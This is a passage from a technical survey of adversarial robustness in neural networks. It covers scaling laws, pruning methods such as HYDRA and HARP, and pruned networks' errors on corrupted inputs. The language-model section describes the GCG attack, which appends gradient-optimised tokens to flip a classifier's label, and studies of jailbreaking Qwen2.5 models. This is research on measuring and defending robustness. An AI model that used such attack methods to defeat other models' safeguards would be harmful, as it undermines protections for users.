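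They also proved a bound of order $n^{1/d}$ that adding parameters cannot lower. For CIFAR-10, $n^{1/d}$ is about 1.004, so the bound only matters when the dataset is exponentially large in the dimension.

Even a smooth network can do badly when someone attacks it on new data. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, compare robust error on the training set with robust error on new data. If an attacker can move each input by a distance of up to $\rho$, and the ordinary training error is $\hat{R}_0$, they show that

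$$\text{robust test error} - \text{robust training error} \;\ge\; \sigma^2 - \left(\sqrt{\hat{R}_0} + L\rho\right)^2$$

If the noise level is 0.04, the training error is 0.01 and the Lipschitz constant is 1, attacks within a distance of 0.05 can raise the training error to at most $(0.1 + 0.05)^2 = 0.0225$. The error on new data can't be below 0.04, because nothing can predict the noise, so the gap between the two errors is at least 0.0175. A smooth network that has fitted noise therefore looks more robust on its training data than it really is. The inequality doesn't contain the number of parameters, so it doesn't determine whether pruning would widen or narrow the gap.

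### Image classifiers of different sizes

Mądry and colleagues tested the effect of capacity by repeatedly doubling the size of a small MNIST network. Their smallest version had two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters, and a layer of 64 units. Very small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class, although they could learn to classify clean digits accurately. Larger networks reached a lower loss on adversarial examples. Their explanation is that a simple boundary may separate two sets of points, but an adversarially robust boundary must also avoid the box of permitted perturbations around each point, which can require a much more complicated shape.

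Bubeck and Sellke compared these results with their law. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% (chance level) to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at 3 million. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so $nd$ would be roughly 1 to 10 million if the effective dimension were between 15 and 150. That range is closer to the observed parameter counts than the rule of one parameter per training example, but they call the comparison highly speculative.

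Their estimate for ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, depends heavily on the effective dimension of the data. They suggest that a robust network would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, assuming an effective dimension in the thousands. One published estimate of that dimension is only about 40, which gives 560 million parameters, and people had already trained networks of that size for robustness.

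Network size has a less consistent effect on robustness without adversarial training. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports that a medium-sized network was the most robust after ordinary training. It also reports that robustness increased with size after adversarial training, with some exceptions under iterative attacks. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) found that extra capacity helped against gradient-based attacks but not against a stronger attack by Carlini and Wagner, and concluded that larger networks merely had smaller gradients.

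If that were the whole explanation, better attacks should remove the advantage. Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*. They ran PGD and AutoAttack on ordinarily trained networks of ten sizes and checked for known ways in which gradient-based attacks fail. The larger networks were still more robust. This is better evidence than the earlier PGD results, although the attacks could still have failed in a way that nobody has identified yet.

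Model size predicts robustness poorly when architectures differ. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) compared networks that label every pixel of a street scene. Attacks affected E-Net (1.5 MB of weights) about as much as Dilated-Net (513 MB). A distilled student often has a different architecture from its teacher, so its parameter count alone is weak evidence of how their robustness will compare.

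More data can also make up for fewer parameters. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images. For perfect synthetic data, their formula for the loss reduces to

$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

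where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and $A$, $B$, $E$ and the exponents are constants fitted to the results. A smaller network has a larger first term, but more data can offset this by reducing the second.

The previous record for accuracy under AutoAttack was 70.69%, set by a 267-million-parameter network. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.59% with a 79-million-parameter network, using the same training compute but more images. They estimate that halving a network from the most compute-efficient size increases training compute by only about 10%. Their best result was 73.71%, with a larger network and 500 million images.

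With 500 million images of 3,072 dimensions each, $nd$ is about 1.5 trillion, thousands of times the number of parameters in any of these networks. This size doesn't contradict the law of robustness, because a network trained on so many different images probably doesn't memorise their noise.

According to the fitted formula, adding parameters and data would raise robust accuracy on this benchmark only to about 90%, partly because some attacks change what an image shows. When three people and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the best network got wrong, 727 no longer clearly belonged to their original class.

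Larger networks also seem more robust to less targeted input changes. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a drop of about 13 percentage points in average error across random perturbations, masks, corruptions and unusual renderings of objects. Despite the title, this is closer to out-of-distribution robustness than to worst-case robustness. The models also differed in architecture and training, so the trend doesn't show that shrinking any one of them tenfold would raise its error by 13 points.

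### Language models of different sizes

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested language models fine-tuned as classifiers, for tasks such as detecting spam and judging whether film reviews were positive. The Pythia models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and the Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion. The main attack, GCG, adds ten tokens to the end of the text and repeatedly replaces them, using the model's gradients to find changes that make the wrong label more likely. The attack success rate included only examples that the model had classified correctly before the attack, so a small model's ordinary mistakes did not inflate it.

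Larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest, though their accuracies on clean inputs were much closer, at 86% and 95%. But on spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. On a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no apparent difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models showed some benefit on two of four classification tasks. Robustness rose steadily with size when the models had to refuse harmful requests, but these versions had also gone through safety training.

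Adversarial training made the effect of model size clearer. In each round, Howe and colleagues generated new attacks against the current model and mixed them with earlier attacks and clean examples. Attacks eventually succeeded less than 5% of the time against models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more total computation, because each training step used more. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) found that adversarial training also helped at every size in search systems that represent queries and documents as vectors, and that robustness then improved smoothly with size.

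However, the smaller models' defences transferred less well to a new attack. When Howe and colleagues inserted the adversarial tokens 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, large Pythia models kept most of the robustness they had gained on the spam task, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. No size was reliably robust when the tokens came at the beginning. A small model can therefore match a large one against the attack it trained on but be easier to fool with a slight variation. Testing a pruned, distilled or specialised model only on familiar attacks could miss a loss of robustness.

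A larger model also takes more computation to attack, because the attacker has to run it many times. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) separates this effect from robustness. In versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, jailbreaking a larger model took more computation, but robustness did not improve to match, and the benefit of size varied between types of attack. Smaller models may therefore be less secure partly because attacking them takes less computation, a difference that matters less to an attacker with a large budget.

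### Learning robustness and storing it

These experiments compare networks trained at different sizes, whereas a pruned network is trained at full size and then shrunk. Learning to resist attacks might take more capacity than storing the resulting weights.

The collapse of small MNIST networks doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. PGD training failed to find robust weights, but such weights may exist. A network can fail to learn a task that it has room to perform, as Michaud and colleagues showed with parity networks.

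Two other results also suggest that larger networks are more robust partly because of how they learn. More training data let a CIFAR-10 network with 79 million parameters beat one with 267 million, and small language models reached the same low attack success rate as large ones after more rounds of training. Neither result shows how small a robust network can be.

The law of robustness, by contrast, concerns the capacity needed to store a solution. It applies to every setting of the weights, however the developer found it, so a pruned network that still fits the noise in its training data is subject to the bound even if it was trained at a larger size.

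A direct test would prune a large, adversarially trained network and train another network of the pruned size from scratch, using the same data, attack and total computation. If the pruned network were more robust, the original's larger size must have helped with learning. If both were much less robust than the original, it would be more likely that the smaller network lacks the capacity to store a robust solution, though this would not be certain, since both procedures might have missed better weights. Any retraining after pruning must include adversarial examples, because training on clean images alone could erase robustness that the smaller network had room to keep. Experiments on pruned networks come close to this test. Distillation adds the complication that a small student may be unable to learn some examples robustly at all.

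## Are pruned networks easier to fool with adversarial inputs?

The effect of pruning on an image classifier's adversarial robustness depends partly on whether the original network was adversarially trained. Networks trained only on clean images have little robustness to begin with, and researchers disagree about whether pruning affects it. Adversarially trained networks are more robust. Simple pruning methods remove much of that robustness, but the best methods preserve most of it on small photographs, even at 99% sparsity.

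### Networks trained only on clean images

Jordao and Pedrini (2021), in *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*, proposed pruning as a defence that takes little computation. They reasoned that attackers exploit excess capacity, so a smaller network should leave them less to exploit. To test this, they removed filters (units that each detect one small pattern), whole layers or both from networks trained on CIFAR-10, then retrained the rest on clean images. Their main attack was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient once and changes every pixel by the full permitted amount, here 8/255, in whichever direction raises the loss.

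Removing 10% of the filters from the 56-layer ResNet56 raised its accuracy under the FGSM attack from 21.6% to 25.3%. Removing layers added 3.2 percentage points, but removing both filters and layers added only 0.4. MobileNetV2, a lightweight network, gained 0.6 to 1.4 points, while the 16-layer VGG16 lost 2.2 points.

These gains are small enough that training details could explain some of them. When Jordao and Pedrini trained the pruned ResNet56 design from random weights, it beat the original by 1.6 or 3.6 points, depending on how long it trained. They also removed one filter at a time without retraining. For about 80% of the filters, this raised accuracy under FGSM and lowered accuracy on clean images by at most one point. Four in five filters probably don't make a network easier to fool, so the result may partly reflect how easily small changes to the network disturb a one-step attack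 like FGSM.

Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle (2021), in *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries*, ran a much broader test with four architectures, nine pruning methods and three attacks at four strengths each. They always attacked the pruned network itself, with full access to its weights, and averaged the results over five training runs. Each round of pruning removed half of the remaining weights, after which they retrained the network on clean images.

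The table gives their results for unstructured magnitude pruning of ResNet18, an 18-layer network, on photographs in ten classes. PGD could change each colour value by up to 1/255. The Carlini–Wagner attack limited the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images, and the Brendel–Bethge attack could change up to 70 pixels by any amount.

| Weights removed | Clean accuracy | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | Brendel–Bethge |
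|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 85.6% | 34.8% | 34.5% | 47.7% |
| 50% | 86.2% | 37.7% | 34.3% | 48.4% |
| 75% | 86.6% | 34.7% | 32.7% | 46.2% |
| 87.5% | 86.8% | 25.8% | 30.9% | 38.7% |
| 93.75% | 86.0% | 15.8% | 23.6% | 25.1% |

The pruned network was slightly more accurate than the original on clean images at every sparsity in the table. Its accuracy under attack held up until about three quarters of the weights had been removed, then fell quickly. A developer who chose the sparsity by clean accuracy would have picked 87.5% and missed a 9-point drop in accuracy under PGD.

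Merkle and colleagues emphasise the "sweet spots" at 50% and 75% sparsity, where the pruned network sometimes beat the original by up to 3.4 points. They suggest that mild pruning mostly removes parts of the network that handle unusual inputs badly. However, they tested ResNet18 on only 256 images, so gains of this size could easily be noise. The 19-point drop under PGD at the highest sparsity in the table is much too large to be noise. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, however, at least one filter-pruned network beat the original even at high sparsity.

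Vora, Patwari and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models*, concluded that removing up to half of a network's filters leaves its robustness about the same. But they made the adversarial images against the original network and tested the pruned one on the same images. This measures how well an attack transfers from the original network to the pruned one, and an attacker who has the pruned weights could make a more effective attack.

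The attacks were also allowed to make very large changes to the images. The limit for PGD was 0.3, which is about 77/255 on the usual pixel scale from 0 to 1. Under a self-adjusting version of PGD with the same limit, the original VGG19 classified 4.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the version with half its filters removed classified 4.1% correctly. Random guessing would get 10%. Both accuracies are so low that we can't tell from this comparison whether pruning made the network easier to fool.

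By contrast, Kaur, Fioretto and Salekin (2022), in *Deadwooding*, describe pruned networks as often far more vulnerable. Like Mądry and colleagues, they argue that a network with few weights can form only a simple boundary between classes, and that this boundary passes too close to some examples.

It is plausible that heavily pruned networks are easier to fool, and the results at 94% sparsity fit this. Kaur and colleagues cite weaker evidence, a 2018 paper by Guo and colleagues titled *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*. Merkle and colleagues describe that paper as finding sparse networks consistently more robust to FGSM.

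### Why these results disagree

Attack strength explains much of the disagreement. When PGD can change each pixel by 8/255, an ordinary network has almost no accuracy left for pruning to reduce, so differences only appear under weaker attacks. Merkle and colleagues used much smaller limits, while Jordao and Pedrini kept the usual limit but took only one step. With more steps, their original and pruned ResNet56 would probably both fall close to zero accuracy, and the 3.7-point gain would mostly disappear.

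The experiments also removed very different amounts. The gain for ResNet56 came from removing a tenth of its filters, and Vora and colleagues stopped at half. Merkle and colleagues also found little harm in that range, and their large losses began at 87.5%. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because deleting a filter removes many weights together and leaves less choice about which weights to remove.

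Retraining also complicates the comparison, because all these studies measure its effect together with that of pruning. In Vora and colleagues' experiments, MobileNet's clean accuracy rose from 79.2% to 83.7% after they removed 10% of its filters. The original had trained for only ten epochs, so the extra training probably helped more than the pruning. The opposite results for ResNet56 and VGG16 suggest that architecture matters too.

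The evidence suggests that mild pruning barely changes how easy an ordinary network is to fool, but heavy pruning makes it easier. An attacker with the weights and the usual perturbation limit of 8/255 can fool both the pruned and unpruned versions almost every time. Someone who needs a classifier to withstand such attacks has to train it for that, whether or not they prune it.

### Gradient masking

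Gradient masking makes a network seem robust because the gradient doesn't lead an attack to the adversarial images that exist within the permitted distance. One cause is extreme overconfidence, which Croce and Hein found in some defences. Randomness inside the network can also cause gradient masking, because the gradient changes every time the attacker computes it.

Pruning could also cause masking. Many image classifiers use units that output zero unless their total input is positive, and a unit at zero passes no gradient back. If pruning leaves more units at zero for a given image, the gradient gives PGD less information about how to alter it. A slightly larger change might switch some of those units on and expose a weakness that didn't show up in the gradient.

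Masking can also make a reported loss of robustness misleading, if it inflated the original network's score. Merkle and colleagues assumed that masking isn't a problem for pruned networks and did not test for it. Their results on heavy pruning would be wrong only if masking affected the original network more than the pruned one, which seems unlikely for an ordinary classifier.

Without gradient masking, accuracy should fall only slightly when PGD gets many more steps and random starting points, and it should reach zero once the attacker can change the image enough. An attack that uses no gradients shouldn't beat one that does, and images made against a different network should do less damage than a direct attack. The pruned ResNet56 passes the last check: it correctly classified about a third of the images made against the original network, compared with 25.3% under direct attack. This makes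 severe masking less likely, but it doesn't show how the network would do against a stronger attack.

*Deadwooding* shows why such checks matter. Kaur and colleagues argue that pruning harms robustness and propose a method meant to prevent the harm. They report that removing 90% of the weights from an adversarially trained VGG16 raised its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD from 51.9% to 59.7%. At 99% sparsity, they report 53.1% under PGD but 60.5% under AutoAttack.

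These two figures are hard to reconcile, because AutoAttack is a stronger test than ordinary PGD and should give the lower figure. One of the evaluations was probably flawed, or the two used different settings.

The method also has a feature that could cause masking. During pruning, it minimises a term equal to

$$1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

where $p_k$ is the network's probability for class $k$. The term is smallest when the network puts all its probability on one class. Kaur and colleagues use it to push examples away from the decision boundary, but a network can also reduce it simply by becoming more confident. Later training on adversarial examples may correct this. Until someone repeats the AutoAttack test, the claim that the pruned network is more robust than the original remains doubtful.

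### Why weight size is a poor guide under attack

An adversarially trained network has real robustness to lose, and magnitude pruning takes no account of it. A linear classifier shows why this is a problem. Suppose it computes a score $\sum_j w_j x_j$, where a positive score means the right class, and an attacker can change each input $x_j$ by up to $e$. The lowest score the attacker can force is

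$$\sum_j w_j x_j - e \sum_j |w_j|$$

If an attacker lowers each input by $e = 0.03$, a weight of 0.1 on an input of 0.5 contributes 0.047 to the score instead of 0.05. A weight of 0.3 on an input of 0.01 contributes −0.006 instead of 0.003. Magnitude pruning deletes the smaller weight, which is the useful one, and keeps the larger weight, which helps the attacker. In this simple case, a positive weight of any size helps under attack only if its input is larger than $e$.

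Deep networks are more complicated, but a weight's importance still depends on the task, and resisting attacks is a different task from classifying clean images. The natural fix is to choose which weights to prune by their effect on the adversarial loss.

### HYDRA

Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, turned this idea into a pruning method. They look for the mask $m$ of at most $k$ ones that minimises the loss on adversarial examples:

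$$\min_{\|m\|_0 \le k} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|d\| \le e} L(\theta \odot m,\, x + d,\, y) \Big]$$

Gradient descent can't optimise a mask of zeros and ones directly, because it works by small adjustments and each entry can only jump between two values. HYDRA therefore gives each weight an adjustable importance score and derives the mask from the scores:

1. Train the full network on adversarial examples.
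2. Set each weight's initial score to the weight itself, divided by the largest absolute weight in its layer and multiplied by a constant for that layer.
3. Hold the weights fixed and train the scores on adversarial examples. To make a prediction, the network uses only the weights whose scores have the largest absolute values. The update then changes every score, including those of the weights it has just left out, so a weight can come back if it would lower the adversarial loss.
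4. Keep the weights with the top scores and delete the rest.
5. Train the remaining weights further on adversarial examples, starting from their values in the full network.

Sehwag and colleagues tested full and pruned VGG16 networks on CIFAR-10, using a PGD attack with 50 steps, ten restarts and a perturbation limit of 8/255. The full network had 82.7% clean accuracy and 51.9% robust accuracy. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

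| Method | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HYDRA | 80.5 / 49.5 | 78.9 / 48.7 | 73.2 / 41.7 |
| Magnitude pruning | 78.8 / 47.7 | 76.7 / 45.2 | 63.2 / 34.1 |
| HYDRA with random initial scores | 75.3 / 44.9 | 72.4 / 42.1 | 66.3 / 36.5 |
| Training from scratch at the pruned size | 74.7 / 45.6 | 71.5 / 42.3 | 34.4 / 24.6 |

HYDRA beat magnitude pruning by less than 2 points of robust accuracy at 90% sparsity and by 7.6 points at 99%. A plausible reason is that retraining can make up for pruning a few of the wrong weights when plenty remain, but not when very few do.

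HYDRA depends heavily on its initial scores. When Sehwag and colleagues started from random scores, it did worse than magnitude pruning at 90% and 95% sparsity. The gradients were much smaller, so training moved slowly and ended at a worse mask. Weight size, the criterion in magnitude pruning, is therefore a reasonable first guess at importance, and HYDRA works largely by using the adversarial loss to correct that guess.

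In the last row of the table, at 99% sparsity, a network trained from scratch reached only 24.6% robust accuracy, while one pruned from a larger network kept 41.7%. A network of that size can therefore be much more robust than training from scratch makes it. The comparison is not perfectly fair, because HYDRA's pruned network also benefited from the full network's training. The pruned network was still 10 points below the full one, so limited capacity probably also reduces robustness at such high sparsity.

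Sehwag and colleagues also checked for gradient masking by running PGD with up to 1,000 steps and 100 restarts, and an ensemble of attacks that included gradient-free ones. The pruned networks followed the same trend as the full ones. The researchers note that some earlier pruning-based defences had lost their robustness once attackers adapted to them.

They also used HYDRA with training methods that prove robustness. These methods compute an upper limit on the loss that any permitted change to an image could cause, instead of running an attack. If the network still classifies the image correctly at that limit, no attack within the same distance can succeed on it. In networks that had no such guarantee, the mask search found sub-networks whose proven robust accuracy was close to the best results of the time, without retraining the weights. Choosing which weights to delete can therefore add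 robustness in some cases, if the search optimises for it.

### Training for robustness and sparsity together

Ye and colleagues had published a different approach a year earlier, in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?* (2019). They used an optimisation method called ADMM, the alternating direction method of multipliers, which in this setting keeps two copies of the weights. One copy, $\theta$, trains on adversarial examples. The other, $z$, has to be sparse, so it keeps only the $k$ largest weights and sets the others to zero. A penalty pulls the copies together:

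$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) + \frac{\rho}{2}\,\|\theta - z + u\|_2^2$$

The number $\rho$ sets the strength of the pull, and $u$ adds up the remaining differences between the copies, so the pull grows wherever a difference persists. The method alternates between training $\theta$ and recomputing $z$. Weights that contribute little to the adversarial loss shrink towards zero, so deleting them at the end does little harm. After the deletion, the method continues adversarial training.

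HYDRA searches for which weights to delete from a trained network, while ADMM changes the weights so that the small ones can be deleted safely. Sehwag and colleagues compared the two on VGG16 with the same adversarial training and found that HYDRA's robust accuracy was higher by 0.7 percentage points at 90% sparsity, 1.1 at 95% and 3.8 at 99%.

According to Merkle and colleagues' summary, Ye and colleagues found in 2019 that a network became less robust as they compressed it further, but that a large network, once pruned, was more robust than an unpruned one with a similar number of weights. This agrees with the comparison between HYDRA and training from scratch. If a developer needs a small robust network, pruning a large one seems better than training a small one.

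Piras and colleagues found 26 methods that aim to keep robustness while pruning. Fifteen prune after training, six before the main training run and five during it. FlyingBird, for example, deletes the smallest weights during adversarial training and restores deleted ones where the gradient is largest. HARP learns importance scores, as HYDRA does, but also learns how much to remove from each layer. MAD estimates how much each weight affects the loss under attack.

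### The same attack on every method

The published scores for these methods aren't comparable, because the researchers used different networks, training data and attacks. Only 9 of the 26 papers used AutoAttack. Piras and colleagues therefore ran the available code for 11 methods and tested the resulting networks with AutoAttack at 8/255.

The table shows their results for unstructured pruning of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. The figures are robust accuracy, except in the last column. Some methods have no entry for the original network because they prune during training or have no separate figure for it.

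| Method | Original | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity | Clean accuracy at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 49.5 | 45.4 | 45.7 | 45.5 | 83.1 |
| FlyingBird | – | 46.5 | 46.1 | 42.0 | 75.4 |
| HYDRA | 46.9 | 43.3 | 42.5 | 38.8 | 72.2 |
| ADMM (Ye and colleagues) | 44.4 | 43.7 | 42.6 | 37.2 | 71.2 |
| TwinRep | – | 42.9 | 41.5 | 36.1 | 65.0 |
| PwoA | 49.5 | 45.4 | 41.3 | 29.0 | 76.3 |
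| Magnitude, sparsity set per layer | – | 42.2 | 39.9 | 37.0 | – |
| Magnitude, equal sparsity in each layer | – | 39.7 | 37.6 | 30.0 | – |

Only HARP and FlyingBird kept more than 40% robust accuracy at 99% sparsity on both ResNet18 and VGG16. HARP lost only 4 points of robust accuracy when it removed 99% of ResNet18's weights, and its clean accuracy was slightly higher than the original network's 81.3%. HYDRA lost about 8 points of robust accuracy on ResNet18. On VGG16, it lost almost none at 90% and 95% sparsity, but at 99% its robust accuracy was 35.6%, compared with the original network's 42.8%.

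Piras and colleagues suspect that the two leading methods do well because they choose a separate sparsity for each layer. This could matter in VGG16, whose first layer has only 64 filters with 27 weights each, or 1,728 weights. If a method removes 99% of the weights from every layer, only about 17 of these survive, so at least 47 of the 64 filters lose all connection to the image. Later layers have over a million weights each and can lose 99% more easily. Ranking all the weights together can instead remove too many from later layers. When Kaur and colleagues ranked them this way with plain magnitude pruning at about 99% sparsity, three middle layers of VGG16 lost all their weights, which disconnected the layers before them from the layers after.

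A simple rule can capture much of the benefit. Piras and colleagues combined magnitude pruning with LAMP, a formula that sets each layer's sparsity without extra training. At 99% sparsity, this raised ResNet18's robust accuracy from 30.0% to 37.0%. That is about level with ADMM and above TwinRep, both much more elaborate methods. They add that papers proposing complicated methods rarely compare them with such a simple baseline.

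The retraining method can also make a large difference. PwoA starts from the same robust network as HARP, but after pruning it trains the network to match the original's outputs and uses no adversarial examples. At 90% sparsity the two were practically equal. At 99%, PwoA's robust accuracy was 16.5 points lower than HARP's, although its clean accuracy was still 76.3%. FlyingBird had almost the same clean accuracy as PwoA, but its robust accuracy was 13 points higher, so clean accuracy is as poor a guide to robustness here as it was for ordinary networks.

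Kaur and colleagues saw an even larger effect with VGG16. When they retrained their 99% sparse network by ordinary distillation, it reached 86.5% clean accuracy but only 9.7% under PGD. Adding adversarial examples to the distillation raised accuracy under PGD to 46.1%. Their evaluation may overstate robustness somewhat, but that is unlikely to explain a 36-point gap. Pruning a robust network and then fine-tuning it in the ordinary way may leave it with no useful robustness, whichever weights the pruning kept.

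Removing whole filters (structured pruning) usually reduced robust accuracy more than removing single weights (unstructured pruning). On ResNet18 at 90% sparsity, HARP had 41.6% robust accuracy with structured pruning and 45.4% with unstructured pruning, while ADMM had 37.3% and 43.7%. TwinRep, which represents each weight as a product of two trainable numbers, was an exception, with 44.3% after structured pruning.

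The re-test also lowered many of the published scores. AutoAttack gave figures 1.7 to 6.4 points lower than those in papers that had reported only PGD results, at the same or a similar sparsity. For example, TwinRep's robust accuracy at 90% sparsity fell from 49.3% to 42.9%. The stronger attack doesn't explain the whole drop, because Piras and colleagues also trained and pruned the networks again, and they couldn't reproduce the published results for two other methods. Differences of a point or two between methods therefore mean little.

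The ranking also depends on how much the attacker can change an image. Piras and colleagues used another attack to find the smallest change that fools the network on each image, which gives robust accuracy at every limit on the size of the change. Among the three best methods, HARP was the most robust to very small changes, FlyingBird to changes in a narrow range around the standard limit of 8/255, and HYDRA to larger changes. A method that ranks first at the standard limit may owe part of its lead to having trained for that limit.

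Results from CIFAR-10 may also overstate how robust pruned networks are on harder tasks. On ImageNet, with the larger ResNet50 network, HARP's robust accuracy fell from 23.4% at 90% sparsity to 12.6% at 99%, and HYDRA's fell from 21.4% to 10.4%. On CIFAR-10, HARP lost no robust accuracy over the same range. A network probably needs more of its weights when it has to separate a thousand classes.

All these tests used convolutional networks. Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compute how each patch relates to the others. Piras and colleagues wrote in 2024 that combining pruning with adversarial robustness in vision transformers was still unexplored. The results may not extend to these networks, partly because the main blocks of a standard vision transformer are all the same size. Choosing a separate sparsity for each layer might therefore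 help less than it does in VGG16, where the first layer is tiny and later ones are much larger.

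## What do pruned networks get wrong on rare and shifted inputs?

Most pruning methods keep the weights that matter for ordinary inputs, so a network can lose half its weights with little change in average accuracy and still do noticeably worse on rare or corrupted inputs. This effect depends heavily on the pruning method, and some pruned image classifiers handle corrupted images better than the originals.

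### How pruning removes what its data rarely use

The table shows an example unit that multiplies four activations by four weights and adds up the results. For each weight, it lists the value, the typical size of the matching activation in the calibration data, and the Wanda score, which is the product of the two, ignoring sign.

| Input | Weight | Typical activation | Wanda score | Contribution to the output |
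|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | −1.5 | 0.1 | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

If Wanda has to remove one weight, it removes the third. On a typical input, this changes the output from 5.45 to 5.60, or by less than 3%. But if the third activation rises to 3 because the input contains something rare in the calibration data, the full unit's output drops to 1.1. The pruned unit no longer responds to that activation, so its output is still 5.6.

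Magnitude pruning would delete the second weight, the smallest, and the output would be off by 2.0 on both inputs. Wanda's error is 0.15 on the typical input and 4.5 on the unusual one, so its advantage over magnitude pruning depends on new inputs resembling the calibration data.

Wanda would still delete the third weight if we added a few unusual inputs to the calibration data. If the weight's activation were 3 in 5% of the calibration inputs and 0.1 in the rest, its root mean square would be about 0.68 and the weight's score about 1.02, still the lowest of the four. The activation would have to be 3 in about one input in eight before Wanda deleted the fourth weight instead. Scoring weights this way makes sense if the goal is a low average error, but rare inputs can still be important.

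Magnitude pruning needs no calibration data, but the training that goes with it can have a similar effect. Training lowers the average loss over the training examples, which depends mostly on the common kinds of example.

### Images on which pruned and unpruned networks disagree

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) looked for the images that account for small changes in average accuracy after pruning. They trained 30 ResNet50 networks on ImageNet at each of several sparsities, gradually deleting the smallest weights during training. They called any of the 50,000 test images a pruning-identified exemplar (PIE) if the most common prediction among the 30 pruned networks at a given sparsity differed from the most common prediction among the 30 unpruned networks. Comparing groups of networks makes it less likely that a disagreement comes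 from one network's random starting weights.

They also tested which classes pruning affected disproportionately. For each class, they measured the gap between the network's accuracy on that class and its overall accuracy, then checked whether pruning changed that gap significantly.

| Sparsity | Accuracy | Classes affected, of 1,000 | PIEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
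| 50% | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |

At 50% sparsity, average accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points, but the change for 170 classes differed significantly from that average. Some of them gained, but the average loss was much larger than the average gain. The significance threshold was 5%, so about 50 of the 1,000 classes would pass by chance. The count at 30% sparsity, 68, is barely higher than that, while the counts at 70% and 90% are far too high to be due to chance, and by 90% the damage is no longer confined to a few classes.

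PIE counts need a baseline because predictions can also change without pruning. When Hooker and colleagues stored the weights as 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers, accuracy stayed at 76.7%, but predictions changed for 2,019 images, more than at 30% sparsity. Many PIEs at low sparsity are therefore probably near-ties, where the most common prediction changes easily. Pruning clearly increases the number of PIEs only at higher sparsities.

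To find out what these images have in common, 85 volunteers examined 1,230 PIEs and other images without knowing which were which. They judged that 44% of PIEs required a choice between very similar classes, such as rock crab and fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the other images. PIEs also more often showed several objects (59% against 40%) or had a wrong or inadequate label (20% against 9%). Visible corruption, such as blur, was about equally common in both groups.

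Some of the lost accuracy therefore matters less than it seems, because a network that disagrees with a wrong label may be right. The crabs are more worrying, because telling them apart may depend on details that matter for few other images. PIEs are also hard for unpruned networks, which correctly classified 40% of the PIEs identified at 90% sparsity, compared with 81% of the remaining images.

Hooker and colleagues also report that pruning disproportionately affects images with uncommon attributes, which could make a network less fair to minorities. They studied this with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, but their accuracy figures are inconsistent. At 90% sparsity, they report 50% accuracy on PIEs, which made up 16% of the images, and 94% on the rest. That implies an overall accuracy of 87%, but they report 94%, so the size of the effect in CelebA is uncertain.

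### Corrupted and unusual photographs

Hooker and colleagues then took networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested them on ImageNet-C, which adds blur, noise, fog and other corruptions to the test images at several strengths. The table shows some of the results.

| Test images | Unpruned | 70% sparsity | 90% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.7% | 75.0% | 72.6% |
| Changed brightness | 69.5% | 67.5% | 64.1% |
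| Fog | 56.2% | 54.5% | 50.4% |
| Zoom blur | 37.2% | 34.6% | 31.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 45.4% | 42.0% | 32.9% |
| Shot noise | 43.8% | 39.9% | 30.8% |
| Impulse noise | 42.2% | 37.9% | 25.3% |

They emphasise relative losses, which make the damage look more general than it was. At 90% sparsity, accuracy fell by 4.1 percentage points on clean images, by 4 to 6 points on nine of the twelve corruptions they list, and by 13 to 17 points on the other three, all of which are kinds of random pixel noise. Heavy pruning made these networks especially sensitive to noise, but most other corruptions hurt them only slightly more than they hurt the unpruned networks.

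ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered photographs, chosen because classifiers tend to get them wrong. Accuracy fell from 0.89% without pruning to 0.62% at 50% sparsity and 0.36% at 90%. The drop at 90% sparsity is a relative loss of 60%, but it amounts to about 40 photographs. Top-five accuracy, the share of photographs for which the right class was among the network's top five guesses, is more informative. It fell from 7.6% without pruning to 6.5% at 50% sparsity and 4.5% at 90%.

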